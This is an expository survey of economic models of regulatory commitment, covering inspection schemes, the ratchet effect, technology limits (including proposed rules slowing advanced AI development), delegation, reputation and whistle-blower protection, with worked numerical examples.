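A regulator may be able to commit to some decisions but not others. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, asks which kind of commitment matters more. In the model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm, and only the firm knows the minimum limit under which it would stay in business. The regulator wants a limit no higher than that minimum. It can't use taxes or subsidies, but it can pay for an inspection that reveals the minimum. The firm can always reject the limit and close.

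Suppose firms' needs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 tonnes. The regulator gains 100 from each firm that stays open, minus the square of the number of tonnes it allows beyond the firm's need, and each inspection costs it 25. If it inspects each firm either for certain or not at all, its best plan is to offer 5 tonnes without inspection and to inspect every firm that asks for more, allowing each of those firms exactly what it needs. This plan costs an average of 16.7 per firm in inspections and unnecessary pollution.

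A regulator that can't commit to anything won't follow this plan. If only firms that need between 5 and 10 tonnes ask for more, it can allow them all 10 tonnes at an average cost of 8.3, much less than the cost of an inspection. Cleaner firms would then ask for 10 tonnes too. Inspection is worthwhile only if the needs of the firms that ask for more vary so much that a single generous limit would cost more than 25 on average. In this example, the limit without inspection can therefore be no higher than about 1.3 tonnes, and the regulator has to inspect 87% of firms instead of 50%.

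| The regulator commits to | Inspections | Average cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and inspections | Random for firms with higher needs | Below 16.7 |
| Standards only | 50% of firms | 16.7 |
| Inspections only | 50% of firms | 16.7 |
| Neither | 87% of firms | 21.7 |

Commitment to standards works because the regulator can set standards that give it a reason to inspect later. It announces that any firm asking for more than 5 tonnes will have a limit of zero unless an inspector visits. Once a firm has asked, the regulator must either pay 25 for an inspection or lose the 100 it gains from keeping the firm open, so it inspects. A rule that a plant can't open until an inspector has passed it works in much the same way.

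Commitment to inspections does equally well here, because once an inspector has found out what a firm needs, the regulator wants to allow exactly that. Ahmadzadeh finds that it can do worse than commitment to standards when some firms pollute so much that they aren't worth the cost of an inspection. A regulator committed to its standards can let those firms close, but one that can change its standards would be tempted to loosen the limit to keep the least dirty of them open, so it may have to inspect some firms it would rather let close. If every firm is worth inspecting, a promise to inspect any firm that asks achieves the same result as commitment to standards.

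With full commitment, the regulator can do better still by inspecting firms with intermediate needs at random and rewarding those that told the truth with a higher limit than they need. The reward encourages honesty, so the regulator can inspect less often. But Ahmadzadeh regards full commitment as unrealistic because a regulator would find it hard to allow pollution it has just confirmed to be unnecessary.

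Ahmadzadeh gives a real example of each kind of partial commitment. The EPA's standards under the Clean Air Act are binding law, but its inspections depend on budgets that Congress sets every year. In the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, the law required independent checks of companies' emissions, but governments gave in to industry pressure and handed out too many allowances.

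The order of events explains why Ahmadzadeh's regulator can manage without random inspections while Khalil's principal can't. Khalil's principal decides whether to audit after the producer has already produced, whereas Ahmadzadeh's firm has only sent a message, and the regulator can still refuse it permission to operate. The trap is therefore more useful for licensing than for dealing with misconduct that has already happened.

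### Promising to look away

An overseer that can commit over many periods can offer fewer inspections as a reward. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, consider an inspector who can visit only one of two firms in each period. A firm that commits a violation gains 1 if the inspector is elsewhere and loses 0.7 if he catches it. Deterring a firm that thinks only of the present requires a 59% chance of inspection, so the inspector can't deter two such firms at once.

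The inspector can't prevent every violation, even if the firms care about the future. At least one firm faces at most a 50% chance of inspection in the first period. If that firm violates once and then always complies, it gains at least 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.15. The best the inspector can do is choose when violations happen.

Under the best scheme, the firms first compete for tokens. The inspector visits one of them, and if it is complying, it gains tokens and the other loses some. The firm with more tokens is then less likely to be inspected, because it has more to lose from a violation. If the inspector catches a firm violating, he inspects it in every later period. When one firm runs out of tokens, he visits it often enough to keep it compliant from then on. The other eventually repeats a cycle of complying for a fixed number of periods and then being able to violate once without inspection.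 The firm inspected more often during the competition wins it and violates more in the long run (Solan and Zhao, 2021, *Dynamic monitoring under resource constraints*).

This seems unfair to the loser, which has done nothing wrong, but rewarding a firm that the inspector didn't visit wouldn't deter violations. If a payoff one period later counts for 90% as much, the scheme reduces the discounted total of violations to 0.36. The total would be 7.46 under an older scheme that sorts firms into three groups with different inspection rates, and 10 under a policy of always inspecting one firm and never the other.

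The gains depend on strong commitment. The inspector has to stay away in each free period, when he knows that the winner is violating. He also has to keep inspecting a firm he once caught, even though it now always complies.

An overseer that can commit faces the simpler question of whether to inspect at random or on a timetable. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) find that a timetable is best when the overseer mainly wants information. Random inspection is better when it mainly wants to motivate the firm, because a firm that knows the date of the next visit has little reason to behave well until shortly before it.

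### When the overseer has private suspicions

A promise to audit can prevent an overseer from using what it knows. A tax inspector, for example, may have an anonymous tip or a hunch from experience that a return is wrong. Henke (2016), in *Essays on Corruption and Enforcement*, shows that an overseer with good private information of this kind may do better without commitment.

Suppose the tax agency promises to audit suspicious returns more often. If everybody is honest as a result, an audit only costs money, so the agency will claim that no return looks suspicious. Nobody can prove otherwise, because only the agency can see its information. To keep everyone honest, it has to commit to auditing all low-income returns at the same rate, whatever it suspects.

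In an example that fits Henke's model, half of 100 taxpayers have high incomes and owe 4 more in tax than the others. An audit costs 2, and a taxpayer caught lying pays a fine of 10. With commitment, the agency has to audit 40% of the returns that report low income, because the expected fine then equals the 4 a liar would save. The agency spends 40 on 20 audits, all of honest taxpayers.

Now suppose the agency has discretion, and its private information about each return is right 80% of the time. It audits half of the low-income returns that look suspicious and none of the others. About 3 of the 50 high-income taxpayers cheat, just enough for the fines to cover the cost of the audits. The agency's only loss is the unpaid tax of 12.5.

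If the information were no better than a coin toss, a quarter of the high-income taxpayers would cheat and the loss would be 50, so the agency would prefer to commit. With these figures, discretion is better once the information is right more than about 56% of the time.

Henke's result compares discretion with a promise strict enough to make everybody comply, so it doesn't show that commitment itself is harmful. A committed agency that tolerated the same small amount of cheating could audit in the same way and would also lose 12.5. It would have a reason to act on its suspicions, since some would be correct.

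The agency could do better than either if outsiders could check its information. It could then commit to auditing half of the suspicious low-income returns, and nobody would cheat. Only 10 of the 50 honest low-income returns would look suspicious, so it would make 5 audits at a cost of 10. Publishing the audit rate need not help cheats escape. Henke points out that an auditor can reveal how likely an audit is while keeping its methods secret.

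## Rules that change as the regulator learns about costs and dangers

Besides learning whether a firm is honest, a regulator may learn what compliance costs the firm or how dangerous its technology is. Either discovery can make the regulator want a different rule. A firm that shows it can comply cheaply gives the regulator a reason to demand more next time, so the firm may prefer not to show it. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

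### Why capable firms hold back

In this invented example, a regulator wants water companies to replace lead pipes. A company earns 10 a year before the cost of the work, and it hands back its licence if the work would cost more than that. Replacing a mile of pipe costs a low-cost company 1 and a high-cost company 2, and no company can replace more than 10 miles a year. So a low-cost company can afford 10 miles a year and a high-cost one only 5. Half the companies are low-cost, but the regulator can't tell which.

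If the regulator had to plan for only one year, it could require every company to replace 5 miles and pay a bonus of 5 to any company that replaces 10. The extra 5 miles would cost a low-cost company exactly 5, so it would be willing to replace them. They would cost a high-cost company 10, so it would stop at 5 miles.

Suppose the current licence lasts one year and the next one lasts two. A company that replaces 10 miles this year reveals that its costs are low. Under the next licence, the regulator can require 10 miles from it without paying a bonus, which leaves the company with no profit. If it had stopped at 5 miles, it would have kept a profit of 5 a year for those two years. To get the company to reveal its costs, the regulator would therefore have to pay a bonus of 15, with 5 for the work and 10 for the profit the company gives up.

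But a bonus of 15 also attracts the high-cost companies. One of them can do the extra miles for 10, keep the other 5 and hand back its licence when the regulator makes the stricter demand. It loses nothing by leaving, because the ordinary requirement of 5 miles already uses up all its earnings. So no bonus can persuade only the low-cost companies to replace 10 miles.

The regulator could wait until the second licence to offer the bonus, when no company has a later period to worry about. It would then lose 5 miles of new pipe from every low-cost company in the first year. It could avoid this loss by promising to pay the same bonus of 5 in all three years. But once it knew which companies had low costs, it would be paying them for work it could require without paying.

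The problem is worst when firms expect to deal with the regulator for a long time. If the second licence lasted only six months, a first-year bonus of 7.5 would be enough for a low-cost company and too little for a high-cost one. The regulator would pay immediately what it would otherwise have promised to pay later, so its lack of commitment would cost it nothing.

In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analysed the ratchet effect, in which a planner revises a firm's incentive scheme after seeing its output. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) allowed a firm's costs to take any value in a range. They found that no first-period scheme can then get every type of firm to reveal its costs, and that under the best scheme many types may behave alike. They also described the trick used by the high-cost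 water companies, calling it "take-the-money-and-run".

In safety regulation, a firm that holds back may be hiding a cheaper way of making its product safe. The regulator then loses both the firm's extra effort and the chance to use the discovery to set a better standard for the whole industry.

### Choosing how much to learn

A regulator that can't commit to how it will use information may want to collect less of it. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2022) turned this idea into a general method for analyzing a designer, such as a regulator, who can commit to today's rules but not to future ones.

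With full commitment, economists can restrict attention to rules under which each firm reports its type and has no reason to lie. This simplification fails when the regulator can later use a truthful report against the firm. Doval and Skreta restore a version of it by having the firm report truthfully to a mechanism that hides the report from the regulator. The mechanism determines what happens in this period and gives the regulator only a posterior probability for the firm's type.

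They prove that this kind of mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome the regulator could reach with a more complicated one. The regulator can therefore describe its options by listing the beliefs it might end up with, the probability that each type of firm leads to each belief, and the outcome that goes with each belief. The list must meet three conditions. Firms must be willing to take part, they must be willing to tell the truth given what the regulator will later do with each belief, and the beliefs must average out to the prior, as Bayes' rule requires.

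Suppose that each mile of new pipe is worth 1.5 to the water regulator. Under the second licence, if the regulator requires 10 miles outright, it gains 15 from a low-cost company and nothing from a high-cost one, which leaves. If it offers the bonus instead, it gains 10 from a low-cost company, after paying the bonus of 5, and 7.5 from a high-cost one. The regulator prefers the strict demand only if it is more than 60% sure that the company has low costs. A low-cost company can therefore tell the truth without losing the bonus, as long as the regulator remains no more than 60% sure that its costs are low.

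A box could sort 100 companies into a group of 75, of which 45 have low costs, and a group of 25, of which 5 do. The regulator sees only which group a company is in. It believes a company in the first group has a 60% chance of having low costs, and one in the second group a 20% chance, so it can keep offering both groups the bonus, and no company loses by being truthful. But the regulator has learned nothing that changes its decision. To learn something useful, it has to let its belief about some companies rise above 60%, and then it must compensate the low-cost companies among them.

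The sealed box is a mathematical device, but a regulator could imitate it by having an outside body collect cost data and publish only averages. This also requires some commitment, because the regulator must be unable to open that body's files.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

A firm developing a new technology is usually the first to learn about its dangers. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what rule a regulator should set when it doesn't know how the firm will learn. In their model, a firm develops a technology in irreversible steps. It has a stronger incentive to continue than society does, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm. The firm has all the information the regulator has and may have more.

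In an invented example with three stages of release, the firm values the gains as highly as society does but bears only a quarter of the losses.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's gain if the technology is safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Society's loss if it is harmful | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Chance of safety at which the regulator wants the stage | 50% | 80% | 92% |
| Chance of safety at which the firm wants the stage | 20% | 50% | 75% |

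Everyone starts out believing the technology has a 60% chance of being safe. Given that belief, the regulator wants only the first stage, while the firm wants two.

Some kinds of learning from a firm's own tests can make society worse off. Imagine 100 such technologies, 60 of them safe, with no regulation. If firms learn nothing, they all stop after stage 2, and society loses 80 in total. Suppose instead that tests after stage 2 expose 20 of the 40 harmful technologies. Of the 80 that remain, 60 are safe, so each now has a 75% chance of being safe, just enough for firms to go on to stage 3. The damage from the 20 harmful technologies still in use then raises society's total loss to 260.

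Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for a pattern in which the firm sees no disaster and grows more confident, but only as much as it needs to keep going, and never enough to satisfy a regulator that knew the same facts. They prove that this is the worst way for a firm to learn under a broad class of rules without a hard limit. They also think it is a natural way to learn about rare disasters, such as a financial crash or an engineered pandemic, because nothing happens until the disaster occurs.

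A tax reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. With a tax of 0.25 per stage, a firm with the original 60% belief stops after stage 1, as the regulator would like. But if tests expose 4 harmful technologies before stage 2 and about 22 more before stage 3, firms continue with the rest.

| Society's total result for 100 technologies | Firms learn nothing | Firms learn in the worst way |
|---|---|---|
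| No rule | −80 | −260 |
| Tax of 0.25 per stage | 20 | −170 |
| No tax, and a limit after stage 1 | 20 | 20 |

The tax corrects the firm's incentives for one belief, which then changes, whereas a hard limit works whatever the firm comes to believe. In an example with risk-averse parties, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that small differences in risk aversion can matter a great deal. Society's risk-aversion coefficient is 2. As the technology grows, society's worst-case payoff levels off if the firm's coefficient is 1.6 but falls without limit if it is 1.4.

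One recommended rule sets no tax on each further step up to a limit and bans any step beyond it. The limit is the point where the regulator would stop if it were developing the technology itself with only its own evidence. This rule gives the best guarantee against every way the firm might learn and, within the proposal's assumptions, every preference the firm might have.

The proof compares the rule with what the regulator could achieve by deciding for itself. No rule can guarantee more than this, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't. The recommended rule guarantees at least this much. If the firm continues to the limit, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops early, it has learned something discouraging, and since the firm is more eager to continue than the regulator, the regulator would also have stopped if it had known the same thing. For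 example, if all 100 firms could tell before stage 1 whether their technology was harmful, only the 60 safe ones would go ahead, and society would gain 60 instead of 20.

The limit moves when the regulator's own evidence changes. Suppose every technology goes through a public trial after stage 1, and 90% of safe technologies and 30% of harmful ones pass. Of the 66 that pass, 54 are safe, or about 82%, so the regulator opens stage 2 for them. The limit stays where it is for those that fail. In an earlier version of the paper (September 2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo held the regulator's beliefs fixed in most of the analysis, and the limit was then a fixed quota.

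### Why the moving limit needs no promise

The regulator has no reason to abandon this rule later, whatever the firm does. If the firm stops before the limit, the regulator can infer that stopping was right and has no wish to encourage it to continue, so the firm can't win easier terms by pausing. If the firm reaches the limit and asks to continue, it may have excellent evidence or be only weakly optimistic. The regulator can't tell which, so it keeps the limit in place.

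Some other rules give an equally good guarantee but don't have this property. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that every rule with the best guarantee against all ways of learning and all preferences sets the same hard limit and doesn't charge the firm more for reaching it than for stopping earlier. These conditions allow the regulator to offer a bonus. Suppose it promises 0.5 to any firm that completes stage 1. If firms learn nothing, society's result is still 20, leaving aside the payment. But a firm that knows its technology is harmful now completes the stage, since it loses 0.25 and collects 0.5. If every firm knew the truth, the bonus would reduce society's result from 60 to 20.

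A regulator that announced such a bonus would therefore want to cancel it before the firm took the next step. A rule without a bonus avoids this problem. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the untaxed limit is the only rule that offers the best guarantee without requiring commitment.

Drug trials are probably the closest real counterpart. A company tests a drug on progressively larger groups of people and can stop at any time, while the US Food and Drug Administration decides between phases whether the trial may continue. Financial regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions have set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms can try out new products under lighter rules but within limits, such as a maximum number of customers. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the legal scholar Hilary Allen, who argues that sandboxes turned some regulators into promoters of the products they had selected.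 In the model, this promotion acts as a bonus that makes firms slower to give up on a harmful product.

### Learning by waiting

The limit on how far a firm may go does not specify when the firm may get there. A regulator can learn about a technology both by watching it grow and by letting time pass, since a side effect may take years to appear however many people use a product. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds time to the model. The regulator now sets a cap for each date, and the firm pays nothing as long as it stays under the cap. The caps limit how much the technology can grow from one period to the next, and they too change with the regulator's evidence.

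Suppose the gain or loss of 1 in stage 1 of the earlier example recurs every year for two years. If no new evidence is due, the regulator wants all 100 technologies to start at once, because it expects gains of 60 and losses of 40 each year. If a conclusive study will report after one year, the regulator should set the first year's cap at zero. Starting at once would bring an extra 60 from the safe technologies, but the harmful ones can't be withdrawn, so they would do 80 of damage over the two years, all of which waiting would avoid. The firms would still start straight away, because they feel only a quarter of that damage.

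A firm may also choose to go more slowly than the cap allows, because it has private reasons to expect bad news. The regulator then has to worry that the firm is delaying something useful. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it needn't. They write the firm's payoff as a function g of society's payoff, with g increasing and getting steeper as the payoff rises. For any slower path the firm prefers,

regulator's gain from going slower ≥ (firm's gain from going slower) / g′(0),

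where g′(0) is the slope of g just above zero. In the example this slope is 1. If the technology is safe, a year's delay costs the firm and society the same. If it is harmful, society saves four times as much as the firm does. A delay that suits the firm must therefore suit society even better.

If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is again the only rule that has the best guarantee and is also what the paper calls time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if, after every possible history, the regulator can't find another way to continue that does at least as well for every way the firm might learn and every preference it might have, and better for some. This must hold even after histories the rule should have prevented, and past payments don't count.

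A rule can fail this test for several reasons. The firm may slow down or speed up to influence the next rule, much as shoppers hold off buying when they expect a shop to cut its prices. The regulator may conclude from watching the firm that certain ways of learning are impossible, so a precaution against them no longer makes sense. Or the technology may have advanced so far that the old plan no longer serves its purpose.

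The main step of the proof shows that a regulator free to change the rule would remove any bonus for speed. A rule with the best guarantee must have the same caps as the speed limit, and it can't charge the firm more in total for keeping up with the caps than for going slower. The charge must therefore stay level or fall as the firm speeds up. If it falls, the firm has a reason to hurry. Koh and Sanguanmoo "iron" the charge by replacing the slope with a flat amount. The firm then hurries less often, and whenever it chooses to go slower for its own reasons, the regulator also gains. The regulator does at least as well under the flat charge in every case and better in some, so it would switch.

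The argument applies this step backwards, starting at the last date and the highest level, where the firm has no choices left and so the charge can't slope. Repeating the step through lower levels and earlier dates removes each remaining slope. This leaves only a flat charge under the caps, which has no effect on what the firm does.

The analysis can also allow for efforts to make a technology safer. If a harmful technology can become safe over time, for example because researchers develop a vaccine, waiting has a second benefit. The speed limit reflects this benefit and keeps its other properties.

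This kind of time-consistency rules out only changes that can't do harm under any circumstances, so a regulator willing to rely on an assumption about how firms learn might still want to change the rule. Suppose the regulator in the three-stage example comes to think that 70% of firms know for certain whether their technology is harmful, and that firms that know it is harmful never start. Out of 100 technologies, the 60 safe ones and 12 of the 40 harmful ones would then complete stage 1, so a technology that completes it has about an 83% chance of being safe. That is high enough for the regulator to want stage 2 to go ahead. The limit therefore holds only as long as the regulator stays as cautious as it was when it set the limit.

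Both papers also assume that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone, since the charges and caps depend on it. This is reasonable for the number of patients in a trial, but less so for the progress of a secret research project. Neither model includes a separate, hidden act of misconduct, so the firm's only secrets are what it has learned and what it wants. A bonus in these models can only tempt firms to go too far, because there is no misconduct for it to deter. The case against bonuses may not apply where a firm could also skip maintenance or falsify a test. There, a reward that the firm would lose if caught might be worth having, and the regulator would face the commitment problem again.

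### When obeying the rule isn't enough

Even a regulator that means to keep its word can make promises that prove impossible to keep, including when the firm it supervises always obeys. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines two promises that people have proposed for slowing down the development of advanced AI. One is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month. The other is a deadline for each advance in capability, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Gan assumes that the AI company follows whatever rule the regulator sets, but the regulator doesn't know how much protection a month of safety research provides.

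Gan takes the figures for a worked scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, so the company has 30 months. Without any safety research, the final system's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. The company therefore has to halve the hazard nearly six times. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan treats as normal. In general, with productivity a relative to that normal level,

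months needed ≥ 17.2/a.

This is more than 30 if a is below about 0.57. No schedule can then satisfy both promises, because even 30 months spent only on safety research would not be enough.

The true requirement is higher, since the company also has to develop the system. In Gan's schedule, the company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development takes an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This schedule keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. Nobody knows whether any schedule can keep both when a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

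At a productivity of 0.69, the schedule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%. But customers receive nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the company's services. If the regulator can rule out anything below normal productivity, a different version of the schedule reduces that loss to 4.1%. Evidence about the productivity of safety research can therefore make an impossible promise possible, or reduce customers' losses under one that was already possible.

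A regulator might instead fix how the company divides its computing power. The regulator then knows when each advance will arrive, but not how much risk remains. If safety research is useless, slowing down can make a catastrophe more likely, because the company spends longer operating dangerous systems without learning how to control them. In that case, a rule reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe in the scenario by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring the company to do its research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

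Gan stresses that the scenario's numbers are judgements, not estimates. The 75% is far above the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, but a lower figure would not change the two productivity thresholds if the ceiling fell in proportion. The thresholds depend more on whether early safety research still helps with later systems. In a version where half the knowledge is lost, the one-year schedule requires higher than normal productivity.

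If productivity proves too low, the regulator has to break one of its promises, even though the company has done nothing wrong. It can still avoid an arbitrary choice by announcing beforehand which promise it would break and on what evidence. Much of that evidence would have to come from the companies themselves, which brings back the ratchet effect. A company that expected proof of productive safety research to lead to a lower ceiling would have the same reason to withhold that proof as a water company has to keep quiet about its low costs.

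## Ways to make the commitment hold

The water regulator could have avoided the ratchet effect by promising the same bonus in all three years, but only if the companies had believed the promise. Overseers can make such a promise more believable in several ways, though each has a drawback.

### Laws, licences and courts

Suppose a phone network costs 100 to build and 10 a year to run for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company needs 20 a year to break even. Once the network exists, the regulator can cut the company's revenue to 10 a year and the company will keep running it, because stopping wouldn't recover the 100. A company that expects this cut won't build the network.

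Spiller (1992) argues in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* that this danger explains why developing countries had privatized many factories but few utilities. A utility's equipment has little use elsewhere, and most of its customers are local consumers, so a government has the power and a motive to exploit it. A factory with general-purpose machines or foreign customers is much safer.

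A government can write the price into a licence that courts treat as a contract. Spiller notes that courts in developing countries often defer to the government over administrative decisions, but that some of the same courts have a long tradition of upholding contracts. A detailed licence relies on that tradition, and in principle the government can't change the licence on its own, even by passing a law. Jamaica, Bolivia, Mexico and the UK regulated utilities this way.

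Levy and Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the UK. It found that very different procedures can work well as long as something restrains arbitrary action by officials. Without that restraint, long-term investment doesn't happen, and public ownership may be the only feasible arrangement. *The Institutions of Regulation* concludes from this that the details of pricing rules matter only once such restraints are in place. The same probably applies to a reward for visible activity, because an overseer gains little from fine-tuning the reward if nobody expects to receive it.

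The drawback of this protection is rigidity. If new equipment cuts the network's running cost from 10 to 4 in the third year, customers still pay 20 until the licence ends. Levy and Spiller accept that commitment may require inflexible rules, and Spiller thinks this is especially likely in countries with a very strong executive, where any discretion to adjust the rules could also be abused.

A generous promise can be harder to keep. Jamaica's licence combined a very high assured return with a long monopoly, and Spiller warned that this might give a future government a reason to renegotiate. Chile relied on a very explicit law, but it also gave more people an interest in keeping the rules by spreading shares widely among the public and splitting the electricity industry into several companies. Argentina left its government a great deal of discretion when it privatized its telephones, and only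 three outside investors wanted to take over the companies.

A regulatory commitment can hold without strong constitutional protection. The UK had no such protection against regulatory discretion, yet Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, report that investment jumped. They attribute the commitment to British courts' habit of upholding contracts, supported by several weak safeguards that reinforce each other. The commitment could survive changes of regulators and ministers, but only if changes of government weren't long-term.

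### Giving the decision to someone else

An overseer can also appoint an official who wants to carry out the rule. In the inspection game, an inspection costs 1 and catching a cheat is worth 5, so firms cheat 20% of the time, the rate at which an inspection's expected benefit equals its cost. Suppose a ministry appoints an inspector who values each catch at 20. Firms then cheat only 5% of the time, because he finds inspection worthwhile at any higher rate. He still inspects 20% of firms, because that rate keeps them indifferent between cheating and complying. Among 100 firms, the ministry spends 20 on inspections and loses 5 on each of the four cheats who escape. Its total loss is 40, compared with 100 when it made the decisions itself.

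A central bank can briefly reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. But people learn to expect it, and then the country has higher inflation with no gain in employment. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposes appointing a central banker who gives more weight to keeping inflation low than society does.

His remedy has a drawback that doesn't appear in the inspection example, where nothing unexpected happens. It does appear in a standard version of the problem, given here with invented numbers. The public wants no inflation and unemployment 4 points below its usual level. It cares equally about the squares of the two misses, and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. A banker who shares these aims produces average inflation of 4%. When a shock would raise unemployment by 2 points,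 he lets inflation rise by another point, so unemployment rises by only 1 point. A banker who gives inflation four times as much weight brings average inflation down to 1%, but he lets unemployment rise by 1.6 points after the same shock.

Rogoff proves that the ideal official gives inflation a large but finite extra weight. In the example, where shocks are typically about 2 points, the best weight is about seven times the public's. An official who cared only about inflation would do slightly worse, because he would ignore the shocks.

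Changing the official's target can work better than changing his priorities. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that the right inflation target can achieve the same result as a binding rule if high unemployment doesn't carry over from one period to the next. In the example, the public tells an ordinary central banker to aim for inflation 4 points below the rate it wants. He overshoots by 4 points on average, so average inflation is the rate the public wants, and he still halves the damage from each shock.

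Delegation can also help when outsiders can check only totals. Melumad and Mookherjee assume that a government can commit to the overall features of its tax audits but not to how it divides them among taxpayers, because outsiders can't verify the details. If the government decides the details itself, it usually does worse than it would with full commitment. It can close the gap by delegating those decisions to a manager whose pay depends only on the totals. For instance, an inspectorate head who gets a bonus for completing a set number of visits doesn't mind if the visits find nothing.

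All this fails if the overseer can easily reverse the decision. Once firms have acted, the ministry would save 15 by cancelling the zealous inspector's 20 inspections, which cost 20 in total and catch one cheat, a benefit of 5. If firms expect the ministry to do that, they will behave as though it had never appointed him. Overruling him must therefore cost the ministry more than 15, perhaps because it requires a new law or causes a public row.

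Governments usually make their commitments harder to break by creating independent regulatory agencies. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, found that these agencies spread across Europe after the early 1980s partly because governments that were privatizing utilities wanted to make credible commitments. The agency's own discretion also needs limits because, as Spiller points out, a runaway agency may bankrupt a company even when the government doesn't want it to.

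### A reputation for keeping promises

An overseer that deals with new firms every year may keep its promises so that future firms will believe it. In the earlier example of 100 firms, 60 of them honest, a promise to reward half of those that comply costs the overseer 50 a year and prevents 25 acts of misconduct. If each act does 3 in harm, being believed saves the overseer 75 − 50 = 25 a year. Breaking the promise once saves it 50 immediately, but if firms never believe it again, it loses that 25 in every later year.

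Let T be what the overseer gains by breaking the promise once, G what it gains each later year from being believed, and δ the yearly discount factor. The overseer keeps its word if

T ≤ G × δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ T/(T + G).

In this example, δ must be at least 50/75, or two thirds. If each act of misconduct caused harm of 4 instead of 3, a δ of one half would be enough.

Turnover shortens the overseer's horizon. In the example, an administration with a δ of 0.9 is patient enough to keep its promise. But if it has only a 70% chance of staying in office each following year, and doesn't care about its successors' credibility, its effective δ is 0.63 and it breaks the promise. Firms also have to notice the breach. If they find out only half the time, δ must be at least 0.8 for the promise to hold.

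Reputation also fails to protect a promise if the overseer would lose more by keeping it than its reputation is worth. With a δ of 0.8, that reputation is worth 100. If the overseer learned, as in the earlier example, that light inspection was more dangerous than it had thought, it would lose 170 by keeping the promise. It would then break the promise, even if the extra danger were limited to this year's firms. The overseer can name such discoveries in advance as exceptions and keep its reputation, provided outsiders can verify them. Otherwise, firms will have trouble telling a real emergency from an excuse.

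A new regulator has no record to protect, but it may be able to build one before it needs one. Chile introduced its new electricity rules while the state still owned the electricity companies, so that investors could see how the system worked before buying them. Spiller notes that the process took several years.

### Not finding out

Not knowing which firms are honest can help an overseer keep its commitment, because it can't act on a fact it doesn't know. Suppose 85 of the 100 firms are honest. If the overseer can't tell which, it willingly rewards every firm that takes the safety measure, since it gains 85 from rewarding the honest firms and loses 60 from rewarding the 15 dishonest ones, a net gain of 25. All the dishonest firms therefore take the measure, and misconduct stops.

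Now suppose the overseer will find out which firms are dishonest before it gives out rewards. It will reward only the honest ones and gain 85, but the 15 dishonest firms will foresee this and continue their misconduct. Finding out saves the overseer the 60 it would lose by rewarding those firms, at 4 each. It is therefore better off not knowing if it loses more than 4 from each act of misconduct.

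This works only if at least 80 of the firms are honest, because otherwise the overseer wouldn't want to reward them all. Banks and Sundaram found that uncertainty about types doesn't benefit a principal, but they studied a different problem, in which the principal can only decide whom to keep.

Ignorance is also hard to maintain. Once all the firms have complied, identifying the 15 dishonest ones would save the overseer 60, so it has a good reason to investigate unless something prevents it, such as a law barring it from certain files or a deadline too short for an investigation. Even then, it might learn who they are from a newspaper report. An overseer that arranges not to hear about dishonest managers may also miss a warning of serious danger, so deliberate ignorance is risky where accidents can be catastrophic.

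### Why an overseer shouldn't act on every complaint

An overseer often depends on insiders to report hidden misconduct. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows why investigating whenever somebody complains, and never otherwise, can silence those insiders.

Suppose an official has a colleague who knows whether he takes bribes. If investigations happen only after complaints, the official can infer from an investigation that she complained. He threatens to ruin her career if one ever begins. She keeps quiet, no investigation follows, and he never has to carry out the threat.

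The overseer can make it harder for an official to threaten a colleague into silence by sometimes investigating without a complaint. The official can't tell which investigations she caused, so his threat must cover all of them to be effective. He will then sometimes have to punish her even though she stayed silent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that retaliating also hurts him, for example because it is risky or disruptive.

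In the model's numerical example, the official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if he is corrupt and investigated. To silence his colleague, he has to make a threat that would lose him between 80 and 90 if he carried it out. The results below use these values.

| Investigations without a complaint | Investigations after a complaint | Official's choice | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | Takes bribes and lets his colleague complain | Yes |
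| 1% | 50% | Takes bribes and silences her | None |
| 7% | 56% | Stays honest | None |

If the overseer moved from the first row to the second, complaints would disappear and it might think it had succeeded, but the official would still be taking bribes. In the third row, complaints disappear because the official stops taking bribes. The overseer has multiplied the investigation rates with and without a complaint by seven, so an investigation is no stronger a sign of a complaint than it was in the first row. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's rule of thumb is to first investigate often enough without complaints that people dare to speak, then increase both rates in proportion.

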